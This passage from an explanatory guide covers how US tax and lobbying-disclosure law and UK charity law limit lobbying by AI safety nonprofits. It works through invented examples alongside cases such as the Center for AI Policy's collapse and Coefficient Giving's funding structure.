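The second donor's floor is $1,250, so she deducts $8,750 and saves 32 percent of that. The third donor saves nothing because his whole gift falls below his floor of $15,000. But the floor applies to his total giving for the year, so if he had already given $15,000 to his university, he could deduct all of his gift to an AI safety charity.

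The tax rules favor charities even more when the gift is shares that have risen in value. Suppose an engineer at an AI company earns $1 million and owns shares worth $100,000 that she bought years ago for $10,000. If she sold them, she would owe 23.8 percent federal tax on the gain, or $21,420, and keep $78,580. If she gives them to a public charity instead, she owes no tax on the gain and deducts their full value above her $5,000 floor, which saves her $33,250. Compared with selling the shares and keeping the money, the gift costs her $45,330.

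She can also give shares directly to a 501(c)(4) organization without paying tax on the gain, although she gets no deduction. At the same cost to her of $45,330, she could give it shares worth about $57,700. Each dollar would have to do 73 percent more good there to match her gift to the charity. If she sold the shares first, she would have only $45,330 to give. The organization can normally sell them tax-free, but if it spends money on election campaigns, the gain may increase the tax it owes on that spending.

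Large donors once had to worry about gift tax as well. The IRS took the position in 1982 that the tax could apply to gifts to 501(c)(4) organizations, and by 2011 it was auditing five donors. It suspended enforcement that July, according to the law firm Caplin & Drysdale's *The Gift Tax and Contributions to Section 501(c)(4) Organizations* (2011). Congress exempted these gifts from the tax in 2015.

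According to the IRS, a company can sometimes deduct a payment to a 501(c)(4) organization as an ordinary business expense, but not the part that pays for lobbying. Companies can also now deduct only the part of their charitable giving that exceeds 1 percent of their taxable income, according to CPA Practice Advisor. A company with $100 million in taxable income could deduct none of a $1 million gift to charity if it gave nothing else.

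### What a private foundation may pay for

Section 4945 of the tax code penalizes a private foundation that pays for lobbying. If a foundation gave Citizens for Tested AI $88,000 specifically for its lobby day, the foundation would owe a tax of 20 percent, or $17,600. If it did not correct the mistake in time, it would owe another $88,000. Managers who knowingly approved the grant could owe tax too.

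But foundations can support charities that lobby, most simply through a general support grant, which the charity may spend on any of its work. The foundation owes no tax if the charity uses the money to lobby, provided the foundation did not earmark it for lobbying (Alliance for Justice, *Grants and Lobbying*, 2024). This holds whether or not the charity has made the 501(h) election (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012).

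Knowing that a charity lobbies does not by itself make a foundation's grant taxable. In an example from the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a charity tells a foundation that it lobbies its state legislature about mental health laws. The foundation's grant is not taxable, even if the charity later spends it on that lobbying. But a grant can be earmarked for lobbying without a written agreement. If the foundation's president agreed with the charity by phone that the grant would pay for an April lobby day, the foundation would owe the tax.

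A foundation can also fund a specific project that includes lobbying. According to the IRS's *Specific project grants*, the foundation's grants to the project for a year must not exceed the amount the charity has budgeted for the project's non-lobbying activities that year.

Suppose Citizens for Tested AI plans a $200,000 project on AI testing, with $112,000 for research and public talks and $88,000 for the lobby day. A foundation may give the project up to $112,000. If it gave $130,000, it would owe $3,600 in tax on the extra $18,000.

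A second foundation could give the remaining $88,000. That is also less than $112,000, and the IRS adds up only grants from the same foundation. Together, the two foundations would have paid for the whole project, including the lobby day, without owing any tax. Each would have given no more than the charity could have spent on research and talks, although the result looks like a loophole. Neither foundation is allowed to agree that its share will pay for the lobbying.

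The limit applies separately to each year of a multi-year grant. If the first foundation promised $100,000 a year for two years, and the charity budgeted only $90,000 for research and talks in the second year, $10,000 of the second payment would be taxable.

The foundation needs a proposed budget signed by an officer of the charity, according to a letter from the IRS. It does not need to forbid lobbying in a grant agreement with a public charity. Alliance for Justice's *The Project Grant Rule* (2023) calls the belief that it must do so a popular misconception. A ban restricts the grant more than the law requires, so a charity that plans a lobby day should ask the foundation to remove it.

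These rules protect only the foundation. Citizens for Tested AI still counts the full $88,000 toward its own ceiling, whoever gave the money.

Foundations find it harder to give to 501(c)(4) organizations than to charities. A foundation must restrict such a grant to charitable purposes, forbid lobbying with it, and check how the organization spends it. The foundation could pay Tested AI Action to publish a balanced study of testing methods, but not to bring volunteers to Congress. Many foundations avoid the extra work by giving only to charities.

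### Donor-advised funds

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, called the sponsor. The donor deducts her gift when she pays into the account, then recommends grants from it, perhaps years later. The new deduction for people who do not itemize excludes gifts to these funds, according to Miami University's *The OBBBA and Charitable Giving*.

Because the donor has already taken her deduction, she cannot simply pass the money to a 501(c)(4) organization. The sponsor must limit such a grant to a charitable purpose and monitor how the organization spends it, or pay a 20 percent tax on the grant. Many sponsors refuse to make these grants. It is much easier to give general support to a charity that lobbies, so a donor with $50,000 in a fund could help Citizens for Tested AI but might be unable to help Tested AI Action.

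As a public charity, a sponsor has more freedom to fund lobbying than a private foundation, but a grant that pays for lobbying counts toward the sponsor's own lobbying limit. Manifund, a funding platform run by a charity, faced this constraint in 2025 when the Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) organization, sought up to $400,000 through it. Manifund's staff offered to commit at least $50,000 of their limited budget for 501(c)(4) groups, but were not sure they could pass on the full amount.

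### How Coefficient Giving uses several entities

A large donor can avoid many of these problems by keeping different kinds of money in different organizations. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work and advises the philanthropists Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, among others. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the staff who investigate and recommend grants typically work for a limited liability company (LLC), which makes no grants itself. The money comes from other entities:

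- Good Ventures Foundation
- donor-advised funds
- Coefficient Giving Advisors, a public charity
- Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) organization

Good Ventures had no employees of its own in 2025, when Open Philanthropy described a similar arrangement under its old name.

If the staff wanted to support legislation on AI testing, they could recommend that Good Ventures Foundation give general support to Citizens for Tested AI, and that the Action Fund pay for a lobby day run by Tested AI Action. The same people would choose both grants, but only the first could be funded with tax-deductible donations.

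Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, wrote that a private foundation would have made gifts toward operating costs deductible but limited the time staff could spend on opportunities outside 501(c)(3) charities. He and his colleagues chose an LLC because flexibility mattered more to them than the deduction. He said they might even recommend support for candidates for district attorney, though he expected the vast majority of recommended grants to remain eligible for charitable funding.

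Coefficient Giving can therefore fund lobbying, and in August 2024 it recommended $3 million in general support for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4) organization. But its structure does not lift the restrictions on money already in the foundation. To fund more lobbying, donors must give new money, without a tax deduction, either to the Action Fund or directly to groups that lobby.

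### The Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy in June 2023. The center wanted Congress to require private audits of the most advanced AI models, backed by a small government office that could block a model if its audit was inadequate. It also endorsed two congressional candidates who had pledged to promote AI safety.

Jason Green-Lowe, the center's executive director, reported 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Three offices accepted the center's edits to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed. In February 2025 the center brought AI safety teams from 14 universities to Capitol Hill to demonstrate the dangers of AI to congressional staff. Congressman Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour. The center then expanded its network to 25 colleges and planned to bring hundreds of volunteers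 to Washington that fall for a national day of action.

By May 2025 the center had ten employees and about $150,000 in cash. It needed at least $1.6 million a year, so the money would last until the end of the month. Green-Lowe appealed to the public for donations, but the center stopped operating within weeks, well before the planned day of action.

The center could hardly have avoided the problem by becoming a charity. With a $1.6 million budget and the 501(h) election, its lobbying ceiling would have been $230,000. Green-Lowe estimated that about 40 percent of the center's work was suitable for a charity. If the other 60 percent had all been lobbying, it would have cost $960,000, more than four times the ceiling. The center was setting up a companion charity to take over the suitable work, and a donor had pledged money for it, but the charity's application was stuck at the IRS.

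Green-Lowe mainly blamed the funders. He looked up the staff of five large AI safety funders and counted the equivalent of 19 people with a background in research and five with experience in political advocacy. He thought this imbalance led the funders to favor research. He also objected that the funders did not score applications against written criteria, so applicants could not tell what was expected. His count depends on public profiles and on weights he chose, such as treating someone with a few political internships as 15 percent of an expert.

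The funders gave different reasons. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups because of "heightened sensitivities and less favorable tax treatment". It praised the center's policy work but doubted its political skill. It also found the center's lobbying record better than expected but not strong enough. Longview Philanthropy said its donors could not fund all the promising opportunities it had. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that the center blurred the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might wipe out humanity. Another grantmaker defended the lack of fixed targets, because a group judged by its number of meetings might just add useless ones.

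People outside the funds were divided too. A former employee agreed that funders undervalued advocacy, but wrote that the center had hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lost two founding members early. One commenter warned small donors to be careful when every major funder had declined to give, since funders often know things they will not say publicly. Another suspected that funders with ties to AI companies were reluctant to slow those companies down, but was not confident that this explained the center's troubles. He noted that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded the center.

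Open Philanthropy's letter shows that the law made the center harder to fund, but the law cannot explain why the money ran out when it did. In 2024, under much the same rules, several donors wrote six-figure checks after half-hour video calls. In 2025 the center's funding fell by more than half. Funders had changed their opinion of the center or of political work, and Green-Lowe himself said that the center's reputation had declined. His complaint about unexplained decisions is fair, since a group that does not know why it was refused cannot improve, but better procedures might not have saved the center.

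### Should donors move from research charities to lobbying?

In 2026, some people in the AI safety community urged individual donors to make smaller gifts to 501(c)(4) organizations instead of larger gifts to charities. They pointed out that research charities such as Redwood Research receive tens of millions of dollars, while most foundations and donor-advised funds cannot easily pay for lobbying. Individuals can, so their money is unusually valuable for that purpose. A donor who planned to give $1 million to a charity could give about $659,000 to a 501(c)(4) organization at the same personal cost.

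The tax calculation is right for a cash gift by the fourth donor in the table. The lobbying figures are less reliable. Supporters of the shift contrast more than $100 million in federal lobbying by the AI industry in 2025 with $310,000 by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The first figure is the total for 11 large technology companies, which also lobby about taxes, competition and other issues. The second covers only one organization's federal lobbying, and is a poor measure of everything that group spends to influence laws. The Action Fund's 2024 tax return shows $501,237 in payments to outside lobbyists alone. This doesn't contradict the $310,000 figure, because the return covers a different year and also includes lobbying of state legislatures, such as the California campaign.

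It is fairer to compare single organizations. OpenAI spent $2.99 million on federal lobbying in 2025, almost ten times the Action Fund's figure. That gap is still large enough to support the argument that lobbying for AI safety is short of money. It has probably narrowed since then, because Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by mid-2026, though not all of that is for lobbying.

One critic replied that the kind of work matters more than the legal form. Charities such as PauseAI US also campaign, and they are short of money too. The critic added that large funders avoid advocacy about extreme risks whether or not a charity does it. This is a good objection, and the 501(h) rules strengthen it, because a charity below its lobbying ceiling can lobby with deductible gifts.

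Citizens for Tested AI has that room. Suppose a donor in the top bracket, who has already given more than her floor, makes an unrestricted gift of $88,000, and the charity uses it for a second lobby day. The extra spending would raise the charity's lobbying total to $176,000 and its ceiling from $175,000 to $183,800. After tax, the gift would cost her about $57,200. Paying Tested AI Action to hold the same event would cost her the full $88,000.

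A donor who wants more lobbying should therefore first ask whether a charity she trusts has made the 501(h) election and how much of its lobbying ceiling is unused. Once charities are near their ceilings, the case for giving to a 501(c)(4) organization is strong, but it depends on the group. Neglect makes an extra dollar more valuable only if the group can use it well, and the Center for AI Policy's funders and director disagreed about whether it could.

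## How US lobbying is reported and the limits are enforced

A donor can learn from a charity's tax return whether it has made the 501(h) election and how much of its ceiling it has used, but often only a year or more after the lobbying. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 provides a quicker record, because organizations that employ lobbyists register with Congress and report on their lobbying every quarter. The Act is separate from the tax limits, so registering does not let a charity lobby more, and a charity that need not register must still stay within its limit.

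### Who has to register

Under the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), an employee counts as a lobbyist only if her employer pays her, she makes more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of her work time for that employer over any three months. A lobbying contact is a communication about legislation or policy with a member of Congress, a congressional aide or a senior official in the executive branch. Time spent preparing for such contacts counts toward the 20 percent.

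An organization must register if it employs a lobbyist and expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. These thresholds took effect in January 2025 and will next change in 2029, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*.

Suppose the outreach director of Citizens for Tested AI works 60 days from February through April and spends 30 of them working on the lobby day. If she also joins two meetings at the Capitol, she is a lobbyist, because the threshold is 20 percent of her time, or 12 days. The charity's spending is far above $16,000, so it must register within 45 days of her second contact, as Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025) explains. If both meetings are on Monday, April 13, the charity has until May 28. The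 45 days would start earlier if the charity had hired her to lobby.

The charity could avoid registering by dividing the work differently. If the outreach director stayed out of the meetings, she would make no lobbying contacts. The executive director could attend ten meetings and still fall below 20 percent if he spent only eight of his 60 days on lobbying. If no other employee met all three conditions, the charity would have no lobbyist and would not have to register, even though its lobby day cost $88,000.

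Representative Delia Ramirez introduced a bill in January 2026 that would narrow this gap. According to Congress.wiki's *Lobbyist Loophole Closure Act* (2026), it would lower the time threshold to 10 percent and treat paid advisers who direct a lobbying contact as if they had made it themselves. Under the bill, the executive director would be a lobbyist, and the outreach director might be.

Volunteers are unpaid, so they do not register. The 20 percent test would not exempt them, since it measures lobbying as a share of the time a person works for the organization. The nurse from Ohio gives Citizens for Tested AI two days and spends all of that time lobbying. If the charity paid her $200, she could count as a lobbyist after her second meeting. Reimbursing her airfare is probably safe because it only covers her costs, but the guidance has no rule on this.

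### Quarterly reports and two ways to count

A registered organization must file a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The report lists the organization's lobbyists, the issues and bills they worked on, and the houses of Congress and agencies they contacted. It does not name volunteers. The organization must also estimate its lobbying expenses to the nearest $10,000, including the time of employees who are not lobbyists and the cost of lobby days, commonly called "fly-ins".

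Most donors' names do not appear either. An organization generally has to disclose another organization that gives more than $5,000 toward its lobbying in a quarter and helps plan it. If Citizens for Tested AI gave Tested AI Action $10,000 for lobbying and helped choose the bill, Tested AI Action would have to list the charity. It would not have to list a foundation that gave money but took no part in the planning.

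An electing charity can calculate its lobbying expenses in two ways. Method A uses the Act's definition of lobbying, which covers only federal lobbying and excludes appeals to the public. Under Method B, the charity reports the same total it must report to the IRS. That total includes state and grassroots lobbying, but not attempts to influence agency rules.

The table shows how the totals could differ for a charity that does four kinds of work in one quarter.

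| Activity | Cost | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby day in Congress | $88,000 | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Asking the public to call Congress about a bill | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Lobbying California legislators | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| Asking a White House official to change an agency rule | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$133,000** | **$98,000** | **$123,000** |
| **Amount reported** | | **$100,000** | **$120,000** |

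The charity must use the same method for a whole calendar year. If it chooses Method B, it cannot subtract its state and grassroots lobbying from the total. Anyone comparing two groups' totals should first check which method each used.

Another federal rule bars 501(c)(4) organizations that lobby from receiving federal grants or loans. Tested AI Action could not accept a federal grant to study testing methods, but Citizens for Tested AI could.

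### One report, line by line

Jeffrey Starr signed the *Lobbying Report* (2026) on July 15, five days before the deadline for second-quarter reports. The issues it lists closely match those in Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc*, so the client is almost certainly AI Policy Network, a social welfare nonprofit.

A lobbying firm enters its income from the client on line 12, and an organization with its own lobbyists enters its expenses on line 13. On line 14, the filer marks Method A, B or C. Method C uses a tax definition meant for businesses and trade associations. AI Policy Network has hired the firm Skyline Capitol, and four filings total $130,000, according to Congress.wiki.

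Line 15 is a code for a broad issue, and the filer completes lines 15 to 19 again for each code. This report has four codes, with specific issues and bills for each on line 16:

- defense, including the annual defense bills and the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act
- trade, including the Chip Security Act and several bills on export controls
- the budget, including money for research on AI alignment and control
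- science, including the AI Risk Evaluation Act and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Three of the four entries also mention "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence".

On line 17, the filer lists the House and the Senate but no federal agency. Line 18 lists seven lobbyists and their former government jobs. Two of them, Chris Stewart and Anderson Ferguson, are former congressmen, and the others include former aides to members of both parties. All seven appear under every code. Lines 19 (interests of foreign entities) and 29 (lobbyists' criminal convictions) have no entries.

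The Act does not require a filer to disclose whether it supported or opposed a bill, which legislators its lobbyists met, or how much it spent on each issue. This report therefore does not show whether a group worried about superintelligence supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, though a reader might guess that it does.

### How reliable the register is

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, checked a random sample of 101 quarterly reports from registered lobbyists for its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026). It estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of reports. Lobbyists may have failed to properly disclose a former government job in about 22 percent of reports.

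Enforcement against people who do not file is weak. The U.S. Attorney's Office in Washington received 12,391 referrals about missing reports for 2016 through 2025. By December 2025, lobbyists had filed the missing reports in only about 46 percent of these cases. The office reported no civil or criminal enforcement actions in 2025, although a knowing violation can bring a fine of up to $200,000.

Congress does not require GAO to look for organizations that should have registered but never did. An AI safety group missing from the register may have broken the law, but it may also have stayed below the thresholds or relied on volunteers.

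### What a tax return adds

Charities report their lobbying to the IRS on Schedule C of Form 990, their public annual return. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025), electing charities complete Part II-A and other charities that lobby complete Part II-B.

In Part II-A, Citizens for Tested AI might report $86,000 of direct lobbying and $2,000 of grassroots lobbying. It would also report its $1 million of exempt purpose expenditures, its ceilings, and up to four years of totals. A donor could see that the charity had $87,000 of its $175,000 ceiling left, but would find no information about the 60 volunteers.

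In Part II-B, a charity must describe everything its employees and volunteers did to influence legislation, even if it cost nothing. Citizens for Tested AI would therefore have to report its volunteers' work if it had not made the election. It should keep a record of that work in case the IRS asks. The compliance company MultiState also recommends time sheets with codes for lobbying and a calendar of contacts with legislators.

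A 501(c)(4) organization does not complete Part II of Schedule C. If it collects membership dues, it may have to complete Part III and either tell members what share of their dues pays for lobbying or pay a tax. It is exempt from these requirements if it has no members or if, for example, more than 90 percent of its dues come from members who each paid $143 or less in 2025. 501(c)(4) organizations, which may lobby without limit, can therefore disclose less about their lobbying on Schedule C than charities do. Form 990 has a separate line for fees to outside lobbyists, but that line leaves out employees' time.

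Tax returns also come long after the lobbying they report. A charity that uses the calendar year must file by the following May, or by November if it gets an extension. Citizens for Tested AI could report its April 2026 lobby day as late as November 2027, while its quarterly report to Congress would be due in July 2026. Charities that normally take in $50,000 a year or less can instead file a short electronic notice, without Schedule C.

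### Registering in California

States have their own lobbying registers, and a group that lobbies California officials must follow the state's Political Reform Act. An employee becomes a lobbyist if she spends at least a third of her paid time in a calendar month communicating directly with state officials. Someone who works 21 days in a month would have to spend seven of them meeting, calling or writing to officials. Preparation time does not count, so few people who organize a single lobby day would qualify.

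In California, an organization without a lobbyist generally still has to file if it spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state legislation or agency rules. Unlike the federal Act, the California law counts money spent urging other people to contact officials. If Citizens for Tested AI spent $20,000 to bring volunteers to Sacramento for a state AI bill, it would probably have to file, even if it had arranged the work so that none of its employees was a lobbyist.

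### Foreign money and foreign direction

The Foreign Agents Registration Act may apply to a group that works with people abroad. It requires people to register with the Justice Department if they try to influence American policy at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal, which can be a government, nonprofit, company or individual.

Foreign money alone does not make a group a foreign agent. If a British donor gives Citizens for Tested AI $50,000 and lets it decide how to spend the money, the charity is not acting for him. If he gives the money for a lobby day and chooses which bill the charity lobbies on, it may well be acting for him.

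The most useful exemption is for lobbyists who register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead. It does not cover work for a foreign government or political party. The wording of the statute covers agents of foreign nonprofits and individuals as well as foreign commercial entities, although the Clerk of the House describes the exemption as one for agents of commercial entities. A group too small to be required to register can qualify by registering voluntarily. It must then disclose any foreign entity that contributes more than $5,000 and pays for or directs a substantial part (generally 20 percent) of its activities.

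ControlAI, which campaigns in Britain and the United States, registered its American organization under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, effective July 2025. Any group with paid lobbyists must register if it passes the Act's thresholds, so the registration is not evidence that the organization acts for anyone abroad.

Another exemption covers academic and scientific work but not political activities. A university could use the exemption for foreign-funded research on AI risk, but not for a lobby day paid for with foreign money.

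### How an IRS examination works

Exceeding the limits on lobbying can lead to an IRS audit. The IRS may begin with a compliance check, in which it reviews the forms a nonprofit has filed. *IRS Investigations of Nonprofits* (Marquez, 2026), a guide from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, describes these checks as voluntary. If the IRS finds a problem, it may open an audit, examine the nonprofit's books, and question its officers and staff.

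Anyone can also complain to the IRS about a nonprofit on Form 13909. A former employee of Citizens for Tested AI might attach time sheets showing that the charity had underreported its lobbying. An AI company that opposed the testing bill could also file a complaint. The IRS does not have to investigate, and confidentiality law prevents it from telling the person who complained what it found.

If IRS agents propose to revoke a charity's status, the charity can normally appeal to the agency's Independent Office of Appeals. After a final decision against it, the charity has 90 days to sue in the U.S. Tax Court, the Court of Federal Claims or the federal district court in Washington. Even if the charity eventually loses, an individual can still deduct up to $1,000 in gifts made while the case continues, until the first court ruling against the charity.

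### How often lobbying costs a charity its status

Nobody outside the IRS can reliably say how many charities lose their tax-exempt status over lobbying. The agency publishes annual counts of its examinations but does not break down revocations by whether lobbying was the reason. Marquez describes audits of nonprofits as relatively rare, and figures quoted by MultiState put the number of charities at about 1.5 million in 2024. Two of the main court cases on how much lobbying is too much, *Christian Echoes* and *Haswell*, date from the 1970s. This suggests that charities seldom lose their status over lobbying, though some may settle with the IRS or give up their status without going to court.

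A small charity is probably much more likely to lose its tax-exempt status by neglecting its paperwork than by lobbying too much. Any charity that fails to file a required annual return or notice for three years in a row loses its exemption automatically. In 2011 the IRS announced that about 275,000 organizations had lost theirs this way.

Confidentiality also makes it impossible to tell from public IRS records whether the agency has ever examined an AI safety group over its lobbying. An examination usually becomes public only if the group discloses it or the dispute reaches a court. The IRS also announces when it revokes a charity's status, but normally without giving the reason.

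### The dispute over enforcement in 2026

Some members of Congress have urged the IRS to investigate particular nonprofits, according to Marquez. The FBI and the IRS have also reportedly started a joint initiative to investigate nonprofits suspected of supporting domestic terrorism. Other lawmakers and nonprofit leaders fear that the IRS could choose its targets for political reasons.

The requests from Congress are public, but what is known about the joint initiative comes from press reports. Neither is evidence that the IRS has punished a charity for its political views. Cohn (2026), in *IRS gives tax-exempt groups closer scrutiny*, reported in June that IRS officials were also working with whistleblowers to improve compliance among tax-exempt groups and businesses, a broader effort that is not specifically about lobbying.

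Federal law offers some protection against political targeting. The president, the vice president, their staff and most cabinet members may not ask the IRS to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. The ban does not cover members of Congress, so a senator who disliked a campaign to slow down AI development could write to the IRS about the group behind it, although the IRS would not have to act.

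A charity can also protect itself by making the 501(h) election and keeping good records. A hostile official would then have to show that the charity had exceeded a dollar limit, or that its main aim required legislation. For Citizens for Tested AI, this protection seems a better reason to file Form 5768 than the risk of an ordinary audit.

A separate dispute concerns the rule that charities must generally give the IRS the names of their largest donors. In July 2026 the legal arm of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation sued to stop the IRS from collecting donor information from nonprofits (Cohn 2026, *Taxpayer group sues IRS over donor lists*). A privacy group has argued in a federal court in Washington that the rule violates the First Amendment (Law360, *IRS Donor Reporting Rule Violates 1st Amendment, Court Told*).

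The plaintiffs can cite the U.S. Supreme Court's 2021 ruling against California's demand for similar donor lists. They can also argue that the IRS regulates 501(c)(4) organizations without collecting their donors' names. But the IRS has a stronger case than California did, because gifts to charities are deductible and the names can help it check whether donors claimed the right amount. A victory for the plaintiffs would give large donors more privacy but would not let charities lobby more.

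## Charity campaigning rules in the United Kingdom

In England and Wales, the legal limit on a charity's lobbying depends on its purpose. A group that exists to change the law cannot be a charity, however little it lobbies, but a charity with another purpose may temporarily spend all its money on lobbying. Charities there have no lobbying ceiling to calculate and no equivalent of Schedule C to fill in.

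### The anti-vivisection case

The National Anti-Vivisection Society wanted Parliament to ban all experiments on living animals. In 1895 Mr Justice Chitty accepted its predecessor as a charity, reasoning that cruelty degrades people, so a society that fights cruelty improves public morals. He saw no need to decide whether a ban would benefit the public.

The question arose again when the Society claimed exemption from income tax on £2,876 of investment income for the year ending in April 1943. The tax commissioners heard extensive evidence that animal experiments had led to cures. According to Radan's *Antivivisection and Charity*, the Society offered no evidence that its aims would benefit the public. The commissioners thought a ban would do grave harm, but they felt bound by Chitty's decision and allowed the claim. In *National Anti-Vivisection Society v Commissioners of Inland Revenue*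 (1947), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the Society by four to one and held that Chitty was wrong.

The majority's first reason was that the Society's main aim was political, because it wanted Parliament to replace an 1876 statute regulating experiments with a ban. An aim could be political without being partisan. In a 1917 case, Lord Parker had given the disestablishment of the Church and changes to marriage law as examples of political aims. He said that a court "has no means of judging" whether a change in the law would benefit the public, so it cannot call a gift to secure the change charitable. Lord Wright added that the Society was free to campaign, but that a tax exemption would amount to a state subsidy. Justice Rehnquist also compared a tax exemption to a subsidy in the American case 36 years later.

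The second reason was that a ban would do more harm than good. Wright thought it would destroy "a source of enormous blessings to mankind" in return for a vague moral improvement.

These two reasons are hard to reconcile, because judges who cannot tell whether a new law would benefit the public seem to have little basis for being so sure that this one would harm it. Opponents of a campaign against advanced AI could also use the second reason, by pointing to the cures that AI might find. The campaigners would have a better answer than the Society had, since they hope to prevent deaths and not just to improve morals. But they would need evidence of the danger, and experts disagree about how large it is.

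Lord Porter dissented. He regarded the prevention of cruelty as the Society's real purpose and legislation as a way to achieve it. He wrote that, on the majority's view, the campaign against slavery would have been charitable only until its supporters asked for a law, and that this would "neglect substance for form".

### Amnesty International's trust

*McGovern v. Attorney-General* (1981) extended the rule to foreign governments. In 1977 the British trustees of Amnesty International set up a trust to help needy prisoners of conscience and their families, seek the prisoners' release, bring about the abolition of torture and inhuman punishment, and research human rights and publish the results. The Charity Commission, which registers and regulates charities in England and Wales, refused to register the trust, and the trustees appealed and lost.

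*Case Comment* (1983), an article in a Canadian journal on philanthropy, sets out Mr Justice Slade's reasons. Nobody disputed that helping poor prisoners was charitable, but seeking their release meant putting "moral pressure on governments". Slade thought an English court could not judge all the local and international consequences if a foreign government gave in. The research would have been charitable on its own, but he read it as an adjunct to the political aims. Since every purpose of a charity must be charitable, the political purposes disqualified the whole trust from charitable status.

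Slade held that a trust is political if a direct and principal purpose is to further the interests of a political party, or to change the law or reverse government policy or decisions in Britain or abroad. A trust to obtain an international treaty on AI would almost certainly be political under this test. He also stressed that trustees may use political means to pursue a non-political purpose.

The result in Amnesty's case might be different today. Following the Human Rights Act 1998, the Charity Commission accepts the promotion of human rights as a charitable purpose, and it no longer treats a call for a government to abolish torture as political activity. It would still refuse a group set up mainly to campaign against the death penalty for adultery in certain countries.

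### What the Charity Commission allows

The Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities*, known as CC9, turns these cases into practical rules. It defines political activity as trying to secure or prevent a change in the law, or in the policy or decisions of a public body, in Britain or abroad. The Commission uses "campaigning" for other work, such as raising public awareness or pressing for the enforcement of existing laws, and sets no limit on how much of it a charity may do to further its purposes.

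English charity law defines political activity differently from how US tax law defines lobbying. Asking a regulator to change its policy is political activity in England, but usually not lobbying in the US. Asking the United Nations to begin work on an AI treaty is also political activity in England, but probably not lobbying in the US. Pressing an AI company to stop training larger models is neither, because the company is not a public body.

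Political activity must support the charity's own purposes. The Charity Commission's guide *Political activity and campaigning by charities* gives the example of an animal sanctuary charity, whose trustees could not campaign for human rights overseas, however worthwhile they thought the cause. In a real case, a charity for young people paid for a newspaper advertisement for an anti-war demonstration. The Commission found the link to the charity's purpose too distant and treated the payment as a breach of trust.

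Political activity also must not become the charity's "continuing and sole activity". In CC9's example, a charity for preserving an English village learns that the local authority is about to approve a large development. The trustees may spend all the charity's resources on opposing it, even without knowing how long the campaign will last, as long as they regularly review the decision. An American charity that did this could lose its tax exemption.

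Under CC9, the Charity Commission's guidance on campaigning, an existing charity may do little besides political activity for a while, but an organization that wants to campaign primarily through political activity cannot become a charity. The difference makes some sense, because a new applicant has no record of other work and can be judged only on its plans. The Commission does not say how long an existing charity may focus on political activity, but it warns that a campaign without a realistic end date may start to look like a political purpose. A group that expects to spend ten years seeking an AI law should therefore plan substantial other work from the beginning.

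A charity must stay independent of political parties. It may support a party's policy on AI but not the party, and it may not give money or other help to a candidate. Its staff can meet members of Parliament (MPs), speak at party conferences and tell supporters how MPs have voted. If they deal with only one party year after year, the Charity Commission may question the charity's neutrality. A chief executive acting in that role breaks the rule by signing a letter to a newspaper in support of a candidate.

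Trustees have to weigh the likely benefits of the activity against its costs and risks. They should ask what else the charity could do with the money, how likely the campaign is to succeed, and whether it could damage the charity's reputation. Emotive material is acceptable if it is accurate and has a sound basis in evidence. Raising public awareness can be a reasonable objective, even if the campaign does not change the law.

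The Charity Commission reports that it has upheld very few complaints about political activity. When it finds a problem, it usually gives advice. Trustees who deliberately misuse substantial funds may have to repay them, and in an extreme case the Commission can remove an organization from the register because its purpose is political.

### An education charity goes to Parliament

AI Risk Explained, an invented English charity, spends £300,000 a year on school talks and a free online course. Under its governing document, its only purpose is to educate the public about the risks of AI. The trustees want to spend £30,000 bringing 80 people to Westminster to ask their own MPs to support a bill that would require outside safety tests of powerful AI models.

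Lobbying Parliament is acceptable in itself. In one of CC9's examples, a refugee charity tries to change the rules on benefits with a petition to Downing Street and a lobby of Parliament. The charity may do this even though the event would take up a tenth of the budget, and it does not have to count its volunteers' hours.

The charity's main problem is that outside tests might make the public safer, but its purpose is to educate people. The trustees could argue that the tests would inform the public. That argument would be convincing if the bill required companies to publish the results, but much less so if the results stayed secret. The trustees would have a stronger case for asking MPs to add AI risk to the school curriculum.

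A broader purpose would solve this, and Safe AI London Ltd, also known as the London Initiative for Safe AI, is a useful model. It became a registered charity on January 14, 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. The register lists research, advocacy and the provision of buildings among the ways it works. Its first purpose is to advance education in AI safety. Its second is to protect public safety and health by contributing to the safe "development, use, governance, and regulation of AI", according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document SAFE AI LONDON LTD*.

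That wording does not mention any law and is neutral on whether regulation should be stricter. AI Risk Explained would need the Commission's consent to add a similar purpose, which the testing bill would clearly support.

The trustees would then have to decide whether the day was worth £375 per participant. They might ask whether a few staff briefings for MPs would achieve as much. They could reasonably answer that MPs listen more to their own constituents than to charity staff, and they should record that reasoning in their minutes. The charity should offer the same briefing to MPs of every major party and tell volunteers not to praise or attack any party when they speak for the charity.

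### A group that exists to ban superintelligence

The Superintelligence Ban Campaign, another invented example, exists solely to secure an Act of Parliament that prohibits the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It plans to bring constituents to Westminster twice a year.

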